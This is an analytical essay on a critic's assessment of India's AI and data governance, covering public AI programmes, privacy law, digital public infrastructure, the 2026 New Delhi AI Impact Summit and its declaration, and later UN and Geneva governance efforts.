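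In his view, India has concentrated on a single aspect, access to data and infrastructure for its own companies. *AI for public good*, a June 2026 article by the development consultants Pachouri and Malhotra, describes several public programmes to provide this access. AIKosh collects datasets from government and business and scores how ready they are for use in AI. Bhashini provides data and models for translating between Indian languages. Developers can also use "sandboxes", controlled environments with subsidised computing, to find safety problems before releasing a product. Pachouri and Malhotra think other countries in the Global South could copy the approach.

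They have a good case, because a start-up that cannot afford data or computing power cannot compete with Google, however good its ideas are. Bhashini may also help with the language problem that Arun describes, since a foreign company has less reason than a public body to build for a small language. These programmes could narrow two of the gaps on Sinha's list, those between North and South and between large and small companies.

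How far they narrow the first depends on who supplies the equipment. The AI Now Institute reported in early 2024 that India had built a public AI supercomputer, AIRAWAT, partly to avoid relying on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. It ran on 656 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, while Meta and Microsoft were using more than ten thousand for theirs. AIRAWAT's chips came from Nvidia, an American company. The government was also considering a cluster of 25,000 processors, to be built with private partners. The institute expected this to leave the existing distribution of power largely in place. India's biggest conglomerates, Reliance and Tata, had signed their own deals with Nvidia. They resemble Slobodian's middlemen because they can profit from India's dependence on foreign chips while building the country's own capacity.

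The programmes do much less for consumers and citizens. If an Indian lender uses a subsidised model to reject a loan, the applicant is no better off than if the lender were American. Citizens may even lose out, because the state also holds a lot of data, and Mishra and Agarwal call it the country's biggest data collector. They find that it treats non-personal data (data not linked to an identifiable individual) mainly as a national resource for domestic companies to share. They criticise the resulting policies for weak privacy protection and for giving too little thought to the government's power to demand access to data. Mishra and Agarwal are lawyers who accept that the policy's motives are good, but their criticism supports Sinha's claim that India has defined "democratisation" too narrowly.

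### The third way in privacy law

Sinha calls India's ambition to find its own way of regulating technology "laudable". The idea he found most promising was the personal data store. People would keep their records under their own control, rather than leaving copies with every company, and release only what a service needed. A landlord could confirm that an applicant earned enough without seeing a bank statement. Sinha thought such designs could build data minimisation (collecting no more data than necessary) into the technology, and he wanted strong legal protections alongside them. In his account, India favoured untested "reg-tech" (technology meant to do a regulator's work) and diluted the privacy principles, which left it with a "highly inadequate" law.

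Some Europeans see the same policy as a model. In *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, a briefing for the think tank ECDPM, Kamath and Teevan (2025) praise India's "techno-legal" approach, which puts parts of the law into technical standards. Their main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which has protocols for "consent managers", services that let people grant or withdraw permission to use their data. They also note that Indian law requires AI developers to obtain specific consent for each purpose and to itemise the data they collect.

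The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows processing without consent for "certain legitimate uses", including the provision of state benefits. Kamath and Teevan overstate this law when they write that it allows no processing without consent. The Act also lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. Sinha's charge is therefore strongest where the state holds the data. It is weaker against private companies, which have real duties under the Act, although the government took two years to start putting it into effect.

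Consent managers also do little to address the complaint in the handbook. They pass on each person's choices and make it easier to give and withdraw consent, but people still decide alone and get no share of the profits. A steward, by contrast, could bargain for the group.

Kamath and Teevan want the EU to work with India, Brazil and Japan on open technical standards, and to turn its habit of exporting rules into a shared "third way". They see the EU's planned digital identity wallet as a first step. Much of their evidence is about scale, such as the more than a billion Indians who use Aadhaar for everything from tax filing to ride hailing. That is good evidence that the technology works for large populations, but not that it protects them. Sinha also thinks Europe can learn from India's experiments with data. He differs from them mainly in how much he trusts the technology without a stronger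 law.

### Infrastructure and sovereignty

Sinha writes that India's third way tends to come back to digital public infrastructure (DPI), with Aadhaar at its core, whatever the problem. He thinks India expects these shared systems to meet conflicting aims. They are supposed to widen access to services and also support profitable businesses. They make it easier to collect data and watch people, yet India presents them as a way to protect privacy. They are meant to offer an alternative to foreign technology giants while relying on those companies' investment.

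Some of these conflicts are manageable. A payment system can serve poor customers and still earn money for the companies that build on it. Privacy is harder to reconcile with the rest, because the detail that makes a record of someone's payments useful to a lender or a tax office also makes it intrusive. Technical design can limit who sees the record, but a legislature or a court has to decide who is entitled to see it.

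Sinha says India insists on digital sovereignty, a state's claim to control its own digital economy, but has often rolled back policies on data flows, content moderation, cybersecurity and digital competition under lobbying and foreign pressure, mostly from the United States. He names no particular policy, but the rules on data flows fit the pattern. A 2018 draft of the privacy law would have made companies keep a copy of personal data in India, while the 2023 Act lets data leave unless the government restricts transfers to a given country. The texts don't show why India retreated, and Indian companies that sell services abroad had their own reasons to want looser rules.

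The government has argued for sovereignty mainly as a means of economic development. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister for information technology, said in 2023 that it was not enough for India to have an AI industry driven by Google, Meta and Indian companies. According to the AI Now Institute, he wanted the country's "own sovereign AI" for use in health care, farming and translation. Such a policy could make India less dependent on foreign companies, but it would not limit what the Indian state does with its citizens' data. Slobodian similarly says that critics are reluctant to embrace digital nationalism because authoritarian governments have imposed the most effective national controls on the internet.

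### The AI Governance Guidelines

Sinha calls India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 "as light-touch as any AI regulation can conceivably be". They propose no new AI law for now, and one of their principles is "innovation over restraint". The government relies instead on existing statutes and voluntary measures. Sinha concludes that the government gives very low priority to the risks AI poses to people.

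The government would say that existing law already covers many of those risks, and that rules written too early could hold back a young industry. Sinha's own argument about weak states partly supports this, and a voluntary code costs little to run. But the handbook reserves light regulation for low-risk uses, and the Guidelines create no new binding duties even for uses the handbook would ban, such as predictive policing based on poor data.

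## What does he make of the AI summits and of India as host?

Sinha wrote about India's AI summit twice, in March 2025, eleven months before it began, and again while it was under way. In the first article, he predicted what the Indian government would do with the event and said what he hoped it might do, and the predictions came closer to what happened.

### What he expected

Sinha thought the turn from safety to innovation at the Paris summit would suit the Indian government. He called its approach to governing AI "lackadaisical", even in health care and facial recognition. As host, it could fill the agenda with innovation, investment and access to AI, and so avoid questions about how weakly it protects people's rights. He also expected it to show off Aadhaar and DPI, as it had when it chaired the G20.

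But he thought a Southern host with some bargaining power could also change the international debate. India, with its many languages, could draw attention to how much better AI handles English than most Asian languages. He urged India and its partners to build on the support open-source AI (models anyone can download and adapt) had received at the Paris summit. Modi had spoken there about the South's lack of computing power, talent, data and money, and Sinha wanted to see what Modi would propose.

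### What New Delhi delivered

Investment was as prominent as he had predicted. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) reports that Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser, named "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world" as one of the goals. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes India's use of AI in DPI as very much on display.

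His prediction about scrutiny holds for the official event, though critics outside it were loud. Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) complained that world leaders praised India's technology while the summit "papered over" the technology's effects on human rights, including discrimination linked to facial recognition and automated public services. FPF's *Taking stock* reports that on 10 February, just before the summit, the government issued binding rules requiring online platforms to label AI-generated content and take down prohibited material within three hours. Those rules cover what people publish but not the state's own use of AI, which was Sinha's worry.

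His hope for languages fared better than his others. Thirteen AI developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to strengthen tests of their models in under-represented languages and cultural settings, and to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, which governments could use to study AI's effects on jobs and skills. Both promises are voluntary, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* notes that signatories may choose their own testing methods. But Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the language promise the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy for it.

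Open source got less, with one sentence in the governments' declaration, qualified by "where appropriate". The governments also took note of a voluntary charter on access to AI resources, which only 25 countries and organisations endorsed. India set a target of 100,000 graphics processors by the end of 2026, which would mainly help its own developers.

### His verdict

Sinha published his second article on 18 February 2026, before governments had adopted the declaration. He argued that France and India had both run their summits as trade events, and that by this standard the New Delhi summit was already a success. He regretted the lack of room to discuss rights, privacy, discrimination and who gains from AI.

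As evidence, he cites a count of sessions by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. This is probably the count its founder published three days earlier in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026). Gupta reports that government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of 793 public events, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent. Chief executives had their own roundtable, but labour leaders and human rights defenders had no forum of similar rank.

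The count shows who ran the sessions but not what anyone said in them, and a ministry can hold a good session on bias. Gupta partly fills that gap with what he calls a rough keyword analysis, which found that words such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level sessions. Brookings, a more favourable observer whose researchers took part, also found the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

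Sinha's larger complaint is that India missed a diplomatic chance to lead the middle powers, countries with real economic and political weight but far less than the United States or China. India had reason to try because the United States had imposed some of its heaviest tariffs on it and Trump kept claiming credit for its ceasefire with Pakistan. India was already making trade deals with other middle powers, and Sinha wanted the summit to add pooled resources and shared markets. If several of these countries offered AI companies one set of terms for access to all their customers, companies would find those terms harder to refuse than any one country's.

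Instead, he wrote, India concentrated on courting American companies, which showed "a lack of ambition and imagination". The investment figures complicate this. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) puts the announcements at more than $200 billion, but the largest pledges it lists came from two Indian conglomerates, Reliance ($110 billion over seven years) and Adani ($100 billion by 2035). Google's AI hub accounts for $15 billion. These pledges better fit Sinha's other criticism, that India's policy favours large domestic companies as well as foreign ones.

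The money is also mostly for data centres, whose environmental effects he does not discuss. Singh and colleagues report that India does not require a comprehensive environmental impact assessment for them. They expect the centres' water use to grow from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, and most existing centres are in cities already short of water.

India's other moves that week support his complaint about alignment with Washington. It joined an American-led group on AI whose members already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presented this as a sign of much warmer relations. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, also used the summit to present American AI as a way for other countries to achieve "strategic autonomy". Under the programme he promoted, partners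 would build their own systems on American chips, cloud services and models, and keep sensitive data at home.

Sinha would presumably see more dependence in that offer. Brookings thinks complete independence is out of reach for most countries and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country knows where it depends on others, spreads its purchases among suppliers and insists on compatible systems. It cites India as a good example. Who is right depends on how much middle powers could get from AI companies by acting together, and nobody has tried that on the scale Sinha has in mind.

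### The declaration

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has seven themes, including access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. Under most of them, governments "take note of" or "recognize" something voluntary, such as a collection of tools for testing AI or a set of principles for retraining workers. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not mention "safety", "privacy" or "human rights".

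The official number of endorsers rose after the summit. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February and 91 on 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. Later accounts give 92. The endorsers include China, Russia and all the G7 countries, among them the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris.

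Sinha had doubted that any declaration would lead to real leadership on AI, because India regulates it so lightly at home. The declaration's wording gives him little reason to change his mind. Gupta cites a precedent from India's G20 presidency, when governments adopted a framework for digital public infrastructure with commitments on human rights and transparency. In the same period, India enacted its data protection law, which transparency activists say fundamentally weakens the right to information.

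### The case for the summit

The fullest defence comes from Singh and colleagues at the think tank Carnegie India. They argue that most countries will use AI built elsewhere, so they need to know how to make it work in their clinics, schools and farms. Earlier summits focused on governing the most advanced models. New Delhi made access and development a legitimate basis for international cooperation, and they think later hosts will find this hard to reverse.

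Their best example is the Global AI Impact Commons, a public collection of AI projects that have already helped people. Each entry records a project's results and what another country would need to copy it. One entry is Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. It needs modest resources and suits countries that share India's common-law tradition, and African courts are now piloting it. Singh and colleagues want the collection to include failures as well, and warn that it will go out of date without permanent staff and funding. They disclose that Carnegie India contributed to the Commons and advised the working group behind it, so they have a stake in it.

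The number and range of signatories also impressed others. FPF says India played an important bridging role, but notes that a voluntary text shows the limits of what governments would agree to. Brookings thinks the American signature may mean that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation even though it rejects binding rules. It also reports that India deliberately opened the event to the public, including thousands of young engineers, whereas the Bletchley summit had been closed.

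Sinha saw some value in the plan for companies to share data on how people use AI, which he thought could help policymakers well beyond India. The Commons is also a practical form of cooperation between Southern countries. But it helps them use AI and does not address who owns it, which Sinha wanted middle powers to contest. A declaration that did contest ownership would probably have lost the American signature, and perhaps the Chinese one, so it is hard to see how one summit could have produced both broad agreement and a challenge to the leading powers.

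### The comparison with climate conferences

Sinha writes that when the summits began in 2023, they raised hopes of something like the UN climate conferences, with evidence-based negotiations and progress on commitments at each meeting. Climate negotiators meet every year under a treaty that nearly every country has joined. They decide by consensus and can draw on reports from a standing scientific panel. Countries return with new pledges, which others can compare with the old ones. By contrast, the host of each AI summit chooses its theme, and a government can ignore one declaration and still sign the next.

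The United Nations has since built something closer to his model. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Before the second meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the co-chairs have to seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, which fall far short of pledges that anyone can check. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that these understandings will feed into a review of the UN's wider digital agreement in September 2027.

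The first meeting also exposed a difficulty for Sinha, who wants both Southern leadership and stronger rights. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars note that the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all based theirs on human rights law. Universal access to AI was the one recurring theme that the scholars thought could lead to commitments. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so the division is not simply between North and South. Still, a consensus led by developing countries might look much like the New Delhi declaration.

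American opposition is another obstacle. Kratsios told the summit that the United States "totally reject[s] global governance of AI". Climate talks have continued despite two American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement, but American absence would weaken an AI agreement more, since American companies build many of the leading models and design most of the chips used to train them.

Sinha ended his article with "Maybe next time." The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Switzerland wants to stress the participation of developing countries, La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports. The Swiss government has also promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out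 strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Neither Switzerland nor the United Arab Emirates is a lower- or middle-income country, so India may remain the only host from the Global South for some time.

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a smaller group of governments launched in 2020, continues alongside the summits. It merged its work with the OECD's in 2024 and follows the OECD's AI principles, but its members include countries outside the OECD, such as India and Singapore. Its council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, according to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). Members agreed to contribute to the summit's collection of testing tools and to develop a policy toolkit with countries that have not joined. Sinha does not appear to have written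 about GPAI. He has an advisory seat at the Global Privacy Assembly, which is unrelated to GPAI.

### What he means by safety

Sinha regrets the summits' turn away from safety, but he does not seem to want a return to Bletchley's focus on catastrophe. His examples in 2025 were health care and facial recognition, where AI can already hurt people. In the 2023 handbook, he and Zulfa call fears of human extinction inflated and stress present harms. He does not define "safety" in either summit article, and his view of the larger risks may have changed since 2023 as the technology advanced.

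Other critics faulted New Delhi for the opposite reason, that it neglected the most advanced AI. Abhishek Singh told Transformer that the risks remained on the table but that "the worst has not come true". Transformer replied that Anthropic and OpenAI had just said they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models, and that retraining workers would be far too little if AI kept advancing quickly. It also reports a proposal from Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School and co-authors to split the talks. Leading AI countries and companies would discuss dangerous capabilities in a small group, while everyone else joined a wider discussion of how AI can serve the public. That might produce firmer promises, but it would leave most of the Global South out of decisions about risks it shares.

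Some in the South want a say in those decisions, and think attention to advanced AI doesn't have to distract from the South's concerns. Ministers and safety experts at the summit discussed how developing countries could shape safety standards together instead of remaining "rule-takers", according to *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a post by the Indian government agency NeGD. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, planned to launch a Southern research network on AI safety at the summit with partners from several countries.

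Evidence since then has strengthened their position. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).
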